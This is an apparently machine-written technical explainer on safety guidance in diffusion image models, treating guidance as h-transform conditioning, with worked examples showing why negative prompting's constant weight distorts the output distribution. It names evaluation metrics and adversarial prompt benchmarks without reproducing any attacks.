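# Safety guidance in diffusion models as conditioning of a stochastic process

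## How a diffusion model makes an image and how guidance changes it

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image models whose weights anyone can download, works this way, and much of the safety research on diffusion models uses its version 1.4. Diffusion models learn from very large collections of pictures, and some of what they learn to draw is unwelcome, including nudity nobody asked for, gore, and close copies of copyrighted work. Some developers respond by retraining the network or editing its weights. Safety guidance changes the denoising steps while the image is forming, without changing the weights. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), which draws this distinction, notes that retraining can make harmless images worse. Guidance requires no training, and an operator can adjust it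 for each request.

### Adding noise and taking it away

Training begins by spoiling good images. Take a clean image x_0, which to the computer is a long list of numbers, and mix it with Gaussian noise ε of the same size:

x_t = a x_0 + s ε, with a² + s² = 1.

The number a sets how much of the image remains, s sets how much noise is added, and the index t marks the noise level. The constraint keeps the overall variance constant if the data start with unit variance. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) uses a standard schedule as a running example, with a = e^(−t/2) and s² = 1 − e^(−t), so the image fades exponentially until almost pure noise remains. Generation runs in the opposite direction. Papers number its steps in conflicting ways, so here "early" steps are those at the start of generation, when the image is mostly noise, and "late" steps are those near the finished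 image.

Write p_t for the probability density of noisy images at level t. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ log p_t(x), and it points from the current noisy image x towards nearby ones that are more probable. The denoiser D(x) is the average of all the clean images that could have produced x, each weighted by how likely it is to have done so. One formula links them:

D(x) = (x + s² ∇ log p_t(x)) / a.

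Statisticians call it Tweedie's formula, and Lu's proof takes only a few lines. The density p_t is a sum of Gaussian bells, one for each possible clean image x_0, centred on a x_0. The gradient of each bell is the bell times (a x_0 − x)/s². Summing these gradients and dividing by p_t(x) gives the score. By Bayes' rule, this is the average of (a x_0 − x)/s² over the clean images compatible with x, so the score equals (a D(x) − x)/s². Rearranging gives the formula. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a geometric interpretation in which one uphill step of size s² on the log-density, followed by a rescaling, gives exactly the denoiser's guess.

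The formulas can be checked by hand for an "image" of one pixel whose value follows a standard normal distribution. The noise described above leaves that distribution unchanged, so the score is −x at every noise level and the denoiser is D(x) = a x. Early in generation, a is near zero and the guess is close to 0, the average of all possible images. Late in generation, a is near one and the guess is almost x itself. With real images, too, an early guess is an average over many different pictures, so it is blurry and gives a safety method little information about whether the finished image will be harmful.

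Nobody can compute the score of real photographs directly, so a network learns it. Usually the network is trained to predict the noise ε from x_t by minimizing squared error. The best prediction under squared error is the average of ε given x_t, which equals −s times the score. A network that predicts noise therefore also provides the score and the denoiser, and papers switch between the three, often without comment.

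With the score in hand, a sampler can run the noising process backwards. Let u be time that runs from noise to image. For Lu's schedule the reverse process is the stochastic differential equation

dx = [x/2 + ∇ log p_t(x)] du + dB,

where dB is a small fresh dose of random noise at every instant. An ordinary differential equation, with no randomness after the starting point, does the same job:

dx = [x/2 + ½ ∇ log p_t(x)] du.

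With an exact score, both equations give the correct distribution of images at every noise level, but the paths differ. In the one-pixel example, the deterministic equation has zero drift, so the pixel keeps its starting value, while under the stochastic equation it changes randomly throughout the run and ends at a different value. Lu warns against swapping one equation for the other when the path matters as well as the distribution at each noise level. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (Mirafzali and Marinescu, 2026) describes a family of samplers between the two that differ in how much noise they inject.

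A computer takes finite steps. The best-known stochastic sampler is DDPM and the best-known deterministic one is DDIM. A DDIM step is easy to state with the denoiser. It treats D(x) as the image and the remainder, (x − a D(x))/s, as the noise, then mixes the two again at a slightly lower noise level:

x_next = a′ D(x) + s′ (x − a D(x))/s.

Any change to D at one step thus feeds into all later ones. The experiments in *Decoupled Safety Control* use 50 steps per image.

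Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, which means it runs the whole process on a compressed version of the image and then uses a separate decoder to turn the result into pixels. The mathematics stays the same, with x standing for the compressed image. However, a detector that works on ordinary pictures has to be run on the decoder's output.

### Guidance

A user wants an image that fits a description c, say "a lighthouse in fog". Bayes' rule, applied at one noise level, splits the score of images that fit the description into two parts:

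∇ log p_t(x | c) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log p_t(c | x).

The first part is the ordinary score. The second involves p_t(c | x), the probability that the noisy image x will fit c once the noise is removed. In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol proposed classifier guidance, which estimates that probability with a classifier and adds its gradient, multiplied by a guidance weight w, to the score. *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models* (Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues, 2024) explains that an off-the-shelf classifier is of little use on very noisy images, so classifier guidance requires training a new one for all noise levels.

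Classifier-free guidance, due to Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans, avoids the classifier. One network learns to denoise both with a text prompt and with an empty one. By Bayes' rule the difference between the two resulting scores is the classifier's gradient, so the sampler can use

guided score = ∇ log p_t(x) + w [∇ log p_t(x | c) − ∇ log p_t(x)].

At w = 0 the prompt has no effect. At w = 1 the formula returns the conditional score, and above 1 it extrapolates past it, which in practice often makes the picture fit the prompt better. Conventions for the weight differ by one. Yoon, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *SAFREE*, a safety method that filters the prompt, write the weights as 1 + ω on the prompted prediction and −ω on the empty one, so their ω = 0 is w = 1 here. The same formula holds with denoisers in place of scores, because the two differ only by a rescaling and a term in x that cancels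 in the difference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, work in that form:

D_guided(x) = D(x) + w [D(x | c) − D(x)].

Safety guidance reverses or modifies the guidance term. Negative prompting, for example, flips the term's sign so that the sampler moves away from a description instead of towards it.

### Conditioning or pushing

With exact scores, guidance samples from a distribution that can be specified in advance only when w = 1. That distribution is the model's images restricted to those that fit c. Lu traces the discrepancy at other weights to the order of two operations. To strengthen a condition, one would raise each clean image's probability of fitting c to the power w and then average over the clean images compatible with x. Guidance averages first and then raises the result to the power w, which is equivalent only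 at w = 1. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, the densities that the guided score describes at successive noise levels are not the noised versions of any single distribution of images. They conclude that guidance is "a controlled departure from the h-transform", the construction in probability theory that conditions a random process on how it ends.

The mismatch is sharper for safety than for prompts. If every finished image is either safe or unsafe, its probability of being safe is 1 or 0. Raising either number to a positive power leaves it unchanged, so the target distribution cannot be made more strongly safe. Only one strength of guidance is correct at each point, and stronger guidance distorts the result.

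We can therefore ask whether a safety method samples from the original model conditioned on safety or only pushes the image away from something. Exact conditioning removes unsafe images and preserves the relative probabilities of the safe ones. Suppose a prompt yields a beach scene in 60 of 100 images, a studio portrait in 30 and nudity in 10. Exact conditioning removes the nudity and still yields two beach scenes for every portrait. A method that yields nine portraits for every beach scene may also remove the nudity, but it changes the balance between safe images, which nobody requested.

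*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats methods that steer a trained model during sampling more generally, as approximations to one target in which the probability of each image x is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/α). Here p is the original model, r is a reward and α is a constant that sets how much the reward counts. A reward of zero for safe images and minus infinity for unsafe ones gives exact conditioning. A finite penalty makes unsafe images rarer but does not eliminate them, which is a weaker but still coherent aim. Many methods consist only of a rule for the next step, with neither aim stated.

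### The usual measurements and prompt sets

No standard benchmark directly tests whether a method conditions the diffusion process or pushes it. Researchers measure harm and image quality separately. They need both measures because a sampler that returned a grey square for every prompt would produce no harmful images but would be useless.

Attack success rate is the share of images generated from adversarial prompts that a detector marks as unsafe. The detector is usually NudeNet, a classifier for exposed body parts. Kim and colleagues count an attack as successful when the image's nudity probability exceeds 0.6, and they also report a toxic rate, the mean of that probability over all images. Thresholds vary between papers. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) follows earlier papers in using 0.45 for Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 0.6 for a newer model, and the list of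 body parts that count also varies between its benchmarks. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) raises the threshold to 0.8 to avoid the false alarms that occur at lower settings. Rates can therefore be compared within a table but seldom between papers.

False alarms can make up a large part of the total. *VisualErase* (2026) reports success rates of 19.5% and 30.5% for two attacks on its own method when NudeNet, at a threshold of 0.45, is the only test. A stricter evaluation for recognisable anatomy found none in either set. NudeNet can also flag too few images. For *Decoupled Safety Control*, five annotators labelled 1,000 images from each of four methods without knowing which method had made each image. NudeNet flagged 29.7% of the images from one method, while the annotators flagged 44.1%. For another method, NudeNet flagged 16.7%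 and the annotators 13.1%. The NudeNet and annotator results ranked the four methods in the same order, so on this evidence the attack success rate is more reliable for ranking methods than for estimating how often a person would object.

Quality measurements mostly use harmless prompts, typically captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, so they register damage to ordinary use. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, passes two sets of images through a network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and computes

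FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

from the two means μ and covariances Σ. Lower means more alike. Kim and colleagues compare 10,000 generated images with 10,000 real ones and obtain 25.04 for unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4. They caution that, because of the Gaussian approximation, a small improvement may correspond to nothing a viewer would notice. Sample size matters too: one and the same method in *Decoupled Safety Control* has an FID of 20.95 on the first 10,000 prompts and 17.14 on the full set of 30,000.

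The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a network that maps images and text to vectors in a shared space. The score is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the prompt's vector, commonly multiplied by 100, so a higher score means a better match. Unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4 scores 31.38 in the same comparison by Kim and colleagues.

Six prompt sets recur in the safety experiments:

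- I2P holds 4,703 prompts meant to elicit inappropriate images of several kinds. *SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) runs NudeNet on the results and counts exposed body parts instead of images, with 646 detections for unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4.
- CoPro covers seven categories: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. NudeNet cannot judge most of these, so researchers use a broader classifier, Q16, and report the average probability that an image is inappropriate.
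- Ring-A-Bell is a set of adversarial nudity prompts, of which experiments commonly use 79.
- UnlearnDiff targets models from which developers have tried to remove a concept; the usual nudity portion has 116 prompts.
- P4D, short for Prompting4Debugging, collects prompts that red-teaming found to be problematic.
- MMA-Diffusion supplies 1,000 prompts that lead to nudity without explicit words for it.

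Kim and colleagues measured attack success rates against unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4 of 79.7% on Ring-A-Bell, 80.9% on UnlearnDiff and 96.2% on MMA-Diffusion. MMA-Diffusion is the hardest set for defences that look for unsafe words, because it contains so few of those words.

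## What exact conditioning requires, worked on a two-outcome example

To judge whether a safety method conditions a model or only pushes it toward safe images, we need to compare it with exact conditioning. The h-function, h_t(x), is the probability that a run whose noisy image at level t is x will end in a safe image. It ranges from near 0, where harm is almost certain, to near 1, where harm is unlikely, and is exactly 0 or 1 once all the noise is gone.

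### From Bayes' rule to a change in the drift

Some of the noisy images at level t come from safe clean images and the rest from unsafe ones. Bayes' rule gives the density of those that come from safe images:

p_t(x | safe) = p_t(x) h_t(x) / P(safe),

where P(safe) is the share of the model's finished images that are safe. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes the constant P(safe) and leaves the same split as for a prompt, with safety in place of the description:

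∇ log p_t(x | safe) = ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x).

The left side is the score that a perfect model of the safe images alone would have. The existing model supplies the first term on the right, so only the gradient of log h is missing. This gradient points towards nearby noisy images with a better chance of ending up safe, and it is large where a small move changes that chance by a large factor.

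Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, reach the same term by looking at how the sampler moves. Suppose the sampler can go from x to many possible next images y. If we know that the run will end safe, the probability of each y changes by the factor h(y)/h(x), with each h taken at its own noise level. In a short step of duration δ, the sampler adds Gaussian noise of variance δ to some mean, and for y near x the factor is close to exp(∇ log h · (y − x)). Multiplying a Gaussian bell by such an exponential keeps its width and moves its centre by δ ∇ log h. For Lu's schedule, the conditioned process is therefore

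dx = [x/2 + ∇ log p_t(x) + ∇ log h_t(x)] du + dB.

Only the drift has changed, and the fresh noise is the same as before. With 50 finite steps, the factor h(y)/h(x) is still exact, but moving the centre of the bell becomes an approximation, which is poor wherever h changes a lot within a step.

This is the h-transform. According to Mirafzali and Marinescu, Joseph Doob introduced it in 1957 for Brownian motion. Didi, Vargas and colleagues (2023) used it in *A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in protein design* to sort existing ways of conditioning a diffusion model by how each one obtains h. They wanted to design proteins around a given fragment, but the same mathematics applies to safe images.

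In an unmodified run, the expected value of h after the next step equals its present value, so h goes up and down without any trend. Its average over many such runs is therefore P(safe) at every noise level. This gives a quick test of any estimate of h. If the estimate's average over unmodified runs moves away from P(safe), the estimate is wrong.

### The same correction written with denoisers

Safety methods often work with denoisers instead of ∇ log h. Let D_safe(x) be the average of the safe clean images that could have produced x, and D_unsafe(x) the average of the unsafe ones. The ordinary denoiser averages over both groups, each with its own probability:

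D = h D_safe + (1 − h) D_unsafe.

Solving for D_safe gives

D_safe = D + [(1 − h)/h] (D − D_unsafe).

The factor in square brackets is the posterior odds of harm, the chance that the run ends unsafe divided by the chance that it ends safe. The safe denoiser therefore shifts the ordinary denoiser's output away from the unsafe average by an amount that depends on how likely harm is at this x. Koulischer et al. published this identity as the basis of Dynamic Negative Guidance, and Kim et al. published it as the basis of the Safe Denoiser.

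Tweedie's formula connects it to the h-transform. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, write the relation as

∇ log h_t(x) = (a/s²) (D_safe(x) − D(x)).

Replacing D by D_safe at every step therefore adds exactly ∇ log h to the score.

### A pixel with two values

Let the image be a single pixel with only two possible values. With probability 0.2 it is −1, which counts as unsafe, and with probability 0.8 it is +1, which counts as safe. After noising, the density of x is the sum of two Gaussian bells centred at −a and +a, both with variance s². The odds of harm are the ratio of their heights at x:

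odds = 0.2 exp(−(x + a)²/2s²) / [0.8 exp(−(x − a)²/2s²)] = 0.25 exp(−2ax/s²).

The only safe value is +1 and the only unsafe value is −1, so D_safe is +1 and D_unsafe is −1 for every x. The ordinary denoiser is 1 minus twice the chance of harm given x.

| Noise level | Noisy pixel x | Odds of harm | Chance of harm | Denoiser D | ∇ log h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a² = 0.01 (early) | −1 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
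| a² = 0.01 (early) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| a² = 0.01 (early) | +1 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| a² = 0.5 (midway) | −1 | 4.23 | 0.81 | −0.62 | 2.29 |
| a² = 0.5 (midway) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| a² = 0.5 (midway) | +1 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The identity holds in every row. Midway through the run, at x = 0, the corrected denoiser is 0.60 + 0.25 × (0.60 + 1) = 1. At x = −1 it is −0.62 + 4.23 × (−0.62 + 1), which equals 1 apart from rounding. At x = +1 the correction only raises the denoiser from 0.97 to 1.

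In the early rows, the chance of harm stays close to 0.2, so even a perfect predictor could hardly improve on the base rate of one in five for an individual run. The correction to the denoiser is still sizeable, since its output has to rise from 0.60 to 1, but the score multiplies that correction by a/s², which is about 0.1 here. The exact push is therefore weak and almost the same for every run.

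Jaiswal and Farooque prove that this flattening is general. The variance of h across noisy images never grows as noise is added, and it tends to zero as a does. They also measured the variance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with "the image is a 3" as the condition. From noise level 100 (late in generation) to noise level 900 (early in generation), the variance fell by a factor of 492, and the average length of the guidance term fell from 2.32 to 0.225.

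Late in generation the difficulty is numerical. At a² = 0.9 and x = −1, the odds of harm are about 43 million, but the exact correction is moderate because D − D_unsafe is tiny and its product with the odds is close to 2. In general the product equals (1 − h)(D_safe − D_unsafe), so it is never longer than the distance between the safe and unsafe averages. A method that estimates the two factors separately doesn't guarantee this bound. *Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) describes the weight as extremely sensitive when harm is nearly certain, which amplifies estimation error, and gives this as the reason practical implementations cap the estimated probability.

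Even midway through the process, an error in the estimated chance of harm can matter a lot, and it matters most in the runs that most need correcting. At a² = 0.5 and x = −1, the true chance of harm is 0.81. An estimate of 0.90 gives odds of 9 instead of 4.23 and a corrected denoiser of 2.82, far beyond any value the pixel can take. An estimate of 0.75 gives a corrected denoiser of only 0.53. At x = +1, doubling the estimate from 0.015 to 0.03 only moves the corrected denoiser from 1 to 1.03.

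### The smallest change that makes every run safe

Many other drifts would also bring every run to +1. The h-transform is special among them because it changes the model least.

The effort of an arbitrary extra drift u, added to the stochastic sampler, is defined as half the integral of |u|² over the run, averaged over runs. In *DiRecT*, a method for planning robot movements, Giaretta, Li and Azizan (2026) pose the problem as minimising this effort, plus any other cost of the plan, subject to the finished plan being safe with probability one. With no other cost, and for Lu's schedule, the solution is u = ∇ log h, and the least effort from a given noisy image x is −log h(x). In the example at a² = 0.5, the least effort is 1.65 at x = −1, 0.22 at x = 0 and 0.015 at x = +1.

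Effort is measured in nats because, by Girsanov's theorem, it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the modified runs from the original runs if both samplers start from the same distribution. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

If the starting noise may change as well, a short argument gives the overall minimum. Let P be the distribution of the original runs and let Q be any distribution whose runs all end safe. Exact conditioning, P(· | safe), gives every safe run 1/P(safe) times its original probability. Hence

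KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(Q ‖ P(· | safe)) − log P(safe).

The first term on the right is zero when Q is exact conditioning and positive otherwise. Any method that always produces a safe output therefore has a KL divergence of at least −log P(safe), and only exact conditioning reaches that minimum. The minimum is 0.22 nats if 20% of outputs are unsafe and 0.01 nats if 1% are. For a prompt with the 96.2% attack success rate that Kim and colleagues measured on MMA-Diffusion, it would be 3.27 nats.

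The KL divergence of the distribution of safe finished images from that of all finished images is also −log P(safe), so the h-transform changes the runs no more than the change in the finished images requires.

The first term on the right measures needless change. In the earlier example, the prompt yields 60 beach scenes, 30 studio portraits and 10 nudes, and removing the nudes requires a divergence of at least 0.11 nats. A method that returns nine portraits for every beach scene has a divergence of 0.81 nats across these categories, 0.70 more than safety requires. Attack success rate would not distinguish this method from exact conditioning, since it is zero for both.

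Exact conditioning can also be written as a reinforcement learning problem. The target of Uehara and colleagues maximises expected reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the original model. Each step of their ideal sampler reweights the model's own step by the exponential of a value function, which accounts for the final reward. An infinite penalty on unsafe images gives exact conditioning, and the exponential is then h. In *DEFT*, Denker, Didi and colleagues (2024) prove the equivalence for conditions given as a likelihood. They also describe the same process as a reweighting of runs and as a regression problem.

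Mirafzali and Marinescu point out that the classical theorem behind the control formula covers only penalties that are bounded above, which excludes the infinite penalty of a strict ban. The KL argument needs no such bound, so the minimum is still −log P(safe) under a strict ban.

### When the result is exact

Sampling with the corrected denoiser gives exact conditioning if all of the following hold:

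- Safe and unsafe are properties of finished images.
- The weight at each noisy image equals the posterior odds of harm there.
- No further scale multiplies the correction.
- The starting noise comes from the distribution it has among safe runs.
- The model's score is accurate.

A rule that classifies the noisy images themselves as safe or unsafe solves a different problem from exact conditioning. In the two-outcome example, such a rule might keep the noisy pixel above zero throughout. Under exact conditioning, every run ends at +1, but the noisy pixel is below zero in 46% of runs at a² = 0.01 and in 16% at a² = 0.5. The rule would interfere with these runs unnecessarily, since they already end at +1.

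Giaretta and colleagues make the same objection to planners that project every noisy plan onto the safe set. In a simulated maze with added obstacles, their method averaged 0.45 violations over 100 runs, against 42.0 for one such planner, and had a better task score (1.50 against 1.12). In a narrower maze, it averaged 0.23 violations against 37.3 and scored 1.62 against 0.16. These results support the argument but don't test it in isolation, because the two planners differ in more than where they apply the constraint, and *DiRecT* replaces the exact control problem with a series of one-step approximations.

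Reviewers sometimes disagree about whether a finished image is acceptable. Didi and colleagues' generalisation of the h-transform covers this case by replacing the yes-or-no event with a probability, here the probability that a reviewer accepts the image. The h-function is then the expected acceptance probability given x. An image that 30% of reviewers would reject can still appear, with 70% of its original weight before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. A strict ban requires a threshold on the acceptance probability.

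With a yes-or-no verdict, a larger scale does not give the sampler a safer target, though raising it is the obvious response when some harm gets through. At scale one in the example, the noisy pixels should follow p_t h_t, which is a single Gaussian with variance s² centred at +a. At scale two, the score belongs to p_t h_t², which is that Gaussian multiplied once more by h. Because log h is concave here, the extra factor reduces the variance below s². But any image distribution, once noised, has variance at least s², so the scaled score does not belong to the noised version of any distribution of images. At a² = 0.5 and x = −1, doubling the scale makes the denoiser return 2.62 when the correct value is 1. Jaiswal and Farooque's sampler is exact at scale one if the score and h are exact, but in practice they use scales above one, as is common with classifier guidance.

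The starting noise matters because it may already favour some endings. In an extreme version of the beach example, the starting noise determines whether a run will end as a beach scene (60 runs in 100) or as one of the other two outcomes (30 portraits and 10 harmful images). If a sampler draws its starting noise as usual and then applies the exact drift, all 40 of those other runs end as portraits. Every image is then safe, but the ratio of beach scenes to portraits is 60 to 40 instead of the two to one that exact conditioning requires. The remedy is to weight the starting noise in proportion to h at the first step, so that fewer runs start from noise that tends to end in harm.

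Didi and colleagues state the h-transform with the ordinary starting noise. Guo and colleagues give the corrected starting distribution in their theorem, but their algorithms also start from ordinary noise. The difference between the two starting distributions is usually small. Denker and colleagues show that it shrinks exponentially with the length of the noising process for the standard kind of schedule. In the two-outcome example at a² = 0.01, the corrected noise has mean 0.10 instead of 0.06, with a standard deviation near one.

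An inaccurate score has less predictable effects. Guo and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the safe part of the training distribution, that is, the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of images. Let ε be the error in the score, η the error in ∇ log h, T the length of the process and ρ a lower bound on the probability of a safe image. Apart from a term for the starting noise, the distance is at most

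(3ε/2ρ + η) √(T/2).

The score error is divided by ρ, so its multiplier rises from 1.9 when 80% of images are safe to about 39 when 3.8% are safe, as in the MMA-Diffusion figure. This is only an upper limit, and real errors may be much smaller, but it is a reason to expect less fidelity on adversarial prompts, where few of the model's images are safe to begin with. Another bound in the paper, on a distance based on how far images would have to move, does not contain 1/ρ. However, it assumes a distribution with a single peak, which even the two-outcome pixel does not have.

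The drift form of the h-transform depends less on a correct score than the denoiser form does. Its one-step derivation doesn't require the drift to come from a correct score, so it works for any stochastic sampler, including one with a prompt guidance weight above 1, as long as h is the probability that this sampler produces a safe image. The denoiser form also assumes that the noisy images in a run are distributed like noised clean images, which is false when the prompt guidance weight is above 1.

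For the same reason, it matters where an estimate of h comes from. Jaiswal and Farooque distinguish the h-function of the training data, which can be learned by adding noise to labelled images, from the h-function of the model's own runs. The two functions are the same if the model reproduces the data exactly. Otherwise, only the model's own h-function conditions the model exactly.

Rejection sampling needs neither h nor a correct score, and it starts from ordinary noise. It generates an image, checks it, and if the image is unsafe, discards it and tries again. With a reliable check, this draws exactly from the original model restricted to safe images. On average it generates 1/P(safe) images for each one kept, which is 1.25 in the two-outcome example and about 26 when only 3.8% of outputs are safe. When most outputs are already safe, guidance should therefore be compared with rejection sampling,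 which is exact and needs few extra images.

### Samplers without noise

The h-transform reweights the random choices a sampler makes during a run. A deterministic sampler makes none after drawing the starting noise, so there is nothing to reweight. In the two-outcome example, the paths of the ordinary differential equation cannot cross, and the lowest 20% of starting values, those below −0.84, all end at −1, the unsafe outcome. The probability of ending safe is therefore 0 below this threshold and 1 above it. The gradient of its logarithm is zero above the threshold and undefined below it, so it cannot guide the sampler. Conditioning these runs on a safe ending means discarding the starting values below −0.84.

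There is a way round this if only the finished images matter. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *h-Flow*, a method for editing pictures with deterministic models, first construct a noisy process with the same distribution as the deterministic one at every noise level. They condition the noisy process and then convert the result back into an ordinary differential equation. For Lu's schedule, the outcome is

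dx = [x/2 + ½ ∇ log p_t(x) + ½ ∇ log h_t(x)] du.

The function h is the smooth function from the table, the share of safe images among the clean images compatible with x. If the starting image is drawn from the conditional distribution and the score is exact, the noisy images at every noise level and the finished images have the right distribution. A pixel that starts at −2 now ends at +1 instead of being thrown away.

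The least-change property no longer holds after the conversion to a deterministic sampler. Two deterministic samplers with different drifts produce entirely different sets of runs, so the KL divergence between their runs is infinite, however similar their images are.

In code, a DDIM step uses D_safe wherever it used D. For example, suppose the noisy pixel is at x = −1 with a² = 0.5 and takes one step to a² = 0.9. With the ordinary denoiser, it moves to −0.84 and is on course for the unsafe value. With the corrected denoiser, it moves to 0.19, and a final step to zero noise takes it to +1.

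## Negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion

The corrected denoiser D_safe depends on the average of the unsafe images compatible with x and on the posterior odds of harm. Nobody can compute either quantity for real images, so negative prompting replaces the average with the model's own prediction for a text description of the unwanted content, and the odds with a constant.

Users need a separate field for unwanted content because text encoders handle negation badly. Koulischer and colleagues point out that Stable Diffusion almost always draws a moustache when the prompt asks for a nineteenth-century gentleman without one. With negative prompting, the user leaves the word "moustache" out of the prompt and types it into the separate field.

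### Two ways to subtract a prompt

Write c− for the negative prompt. One version takes ordinary prompt guidance and subtracts the negative prompt's direction with a weight λ:

D_guided = D + w [D(x | c) − D] − λ [D(x | c−) − D].

*ContrastiveCFG* (Chang, Lee et al., 2026) gives the usual case, λ = w, where the formula simplifies to D + w [D(x | c) − D(x | c−)].

The other version puts the negative prompt where the empty prompt used to be:

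D_guided = D(x | c−) + w [D(x | c) − D(x | c−)].

Guo and Du (2025), in *VSF*, call this the common implementation. It costs nothing extra, since the sampler still makes two predictions per step. Rearranging the terms gives

D_guided = D(x | c) + (w − 1) [D(x | c) − D(x | c−)],

which has the same shape as the exact correction. The prompted denoiser takes the place of D, the negative prompt's denoiser takes the place of D_unsafe, and w − 1 takes the place of the odds of harm. At a prompt weight of 7.5, a common setting, the odds are therefore stuck at 6.5, the right value for a noisy image with an 87% chance of ending in harm. At w = 1 the negative prompt has no effect at all. An operator who uses this version cannot strengthen the prompt without also strengthening the avoidance.

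The substitute for D_unsafe is also approximate. Exact conditioning needs the average of the unsafe images that fit the user's prompt, but the negative prompt "nudity" gives an average over images of nudity in general, most of which look nothing like the requested picture.

Neither version suits newer models distilled to run in one to eight steps, because those models run without classifier-free guidance. When Guo and Du forced guidance onto such a model to remove a lake from a winter landscape, the picture came out oversaturated and still contained the lake. Their method instead flips the sign of the negative prompt's contribution inside the network's attention layers. On 200 difficult prompt pairs, such as a bicycle without wheels, it scored 0.420 for leaving out the unwanted element at its quality setting, compared with 0.300 for ordinary negative prompting on a full-length model.

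### What a constant weight implies

Leave the user's prompt aside and consider only the subtraction. In terms of scores, it is

∇ log p_t(x) − λ [∇ log p_t(x | c−) − ∇ log p_t(x)].

By Bayes' rule the bracket equals ∇ log p_t(c− | x), so the whole expression is the gradient of the logarithm of

p_t(x) / p_t(c− | x)^λ.

Exact conditioning would multiply p_t(x) by 1 − p_t(c− | x), a number between 0 and 1. Negative prompting instead divides p_t(x) by p_t(c− | x)^λ, and the quotient has no upper limit.

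A probability density must have a finite total so that it can be rescaled to one. Koulischer and colleagues point out that this density may not, because it divides by the probability that an image matches c−. Where that probability is zero, the density is infinite, and if there are many such images, no constant can rescale the total to one. The problem gets worse as the classifier improves, because a good classifier gives plainly harmless images a probability of zero or nearly zero.

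Small but non-zero probabilities also cause trouble, because dividing by them favours the images least related to the unwanted concept. The earlier example prompt yields two beach scenes for every studio portrait. If the classifier gives beach scenes a 1% chance of containing nudity and portraits a 0.1% chance, then at λ = 1 the division multiplies the weight of beach scenes by 100 and that of portraits by 1,000. The target then has five portraits for every beach scene, although both kinds of image are harmless.

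The two-outcome pixel shows what this does to a single step. Since D = h D_safe + (1 − h) D_unsafe, we have

D − D_unsafe = h (D_safe − D_unsafe).

A constant weight thus pushes in proportion to h, the chance that the run is already safe. The exact push is (1 − h)(D_safe − D_unsafe), in proportion to the chance of harm. At a² = 0.5 and a constant weight of 1 the numbers are:

| Noisy pixel x | Chance of harm | Exact push | Constant-weight push | Denoiser with constant weight |
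|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.81 | 1.62 | 0.38 | −0.24 |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.20 |
| +1 | 0.015 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 2.94 |

The correct value in the last column is 1 in every row. The push is weakest where harm is most likely, and too strong where almost no correction is needed. It is the right size only at x = −0.49, where harm and safety are equally likely.

For this pixel, the implied density at a² = 0.5 is a sum of three Gaussians that correspond to clean values of −1, +1 and +3, with weights of 0.1%, 0.9% and 99%. No image in the model's distribution has the value +3. At a² = 0.01 the weights are 4%, 31% and 65%, so no single distribution of images could produce the densities at all noise levels. As the noise vanishes, the integral of the unnormalized density grows without limit.

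In a numerical solution of the deterministic sampler, about 2% of full runs still end at −1 and the other 98% end at +3. A detector that looked only for −1 would show harm falling from 20% to 2%, but no run ends at +1, the only safe value in the model's distribution.

Koulischer and colleagues ran a similar test on a one-dimensional mixture of Gaussians, where the task was to avoid one of the Gaussians. Negative guidance weighted by the exact posterior gave the same result as positive guidance towards the remaining Gaussians, but with a constant weight of 1 it failed completely to reproduce them. Chang and colleagues saw similar damage in a toy dataset with three clusters, where a negative prompt for one class shifted the two clusters that contained no members of that class.

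Koulischer and colleagues caution that the failure in one dimension does not establish an equally strong failure in high dimensions. Their examples use simple, well-separated bell-shaped distributions, while real images have a far more complex posterior. Negative prompting has also proved useful in practice.

They also found signs of the same fault in Stable Diffusion 2. For each of five prompts, they compared a related negative prompt with an irrelevant one, for example "egg, sausage" and "the view of a skyline" for an English breakfast. They used the similarity of CLIP vectors to measure how far each negative prompt moved the image from its unguided version. Averaged over the prompts, the two similarities differed by only about 0.01, so the irrelevant text changed the picture almost as much as the relevant text. In one case, the negative prompt "kids playing football" removed every person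 from a medieval feast. Five prompts is a small sample, but the result would be expected from a constant weight, which stays the same even when the negative prompt is irrelevant to the image.

### What guidance samples in general

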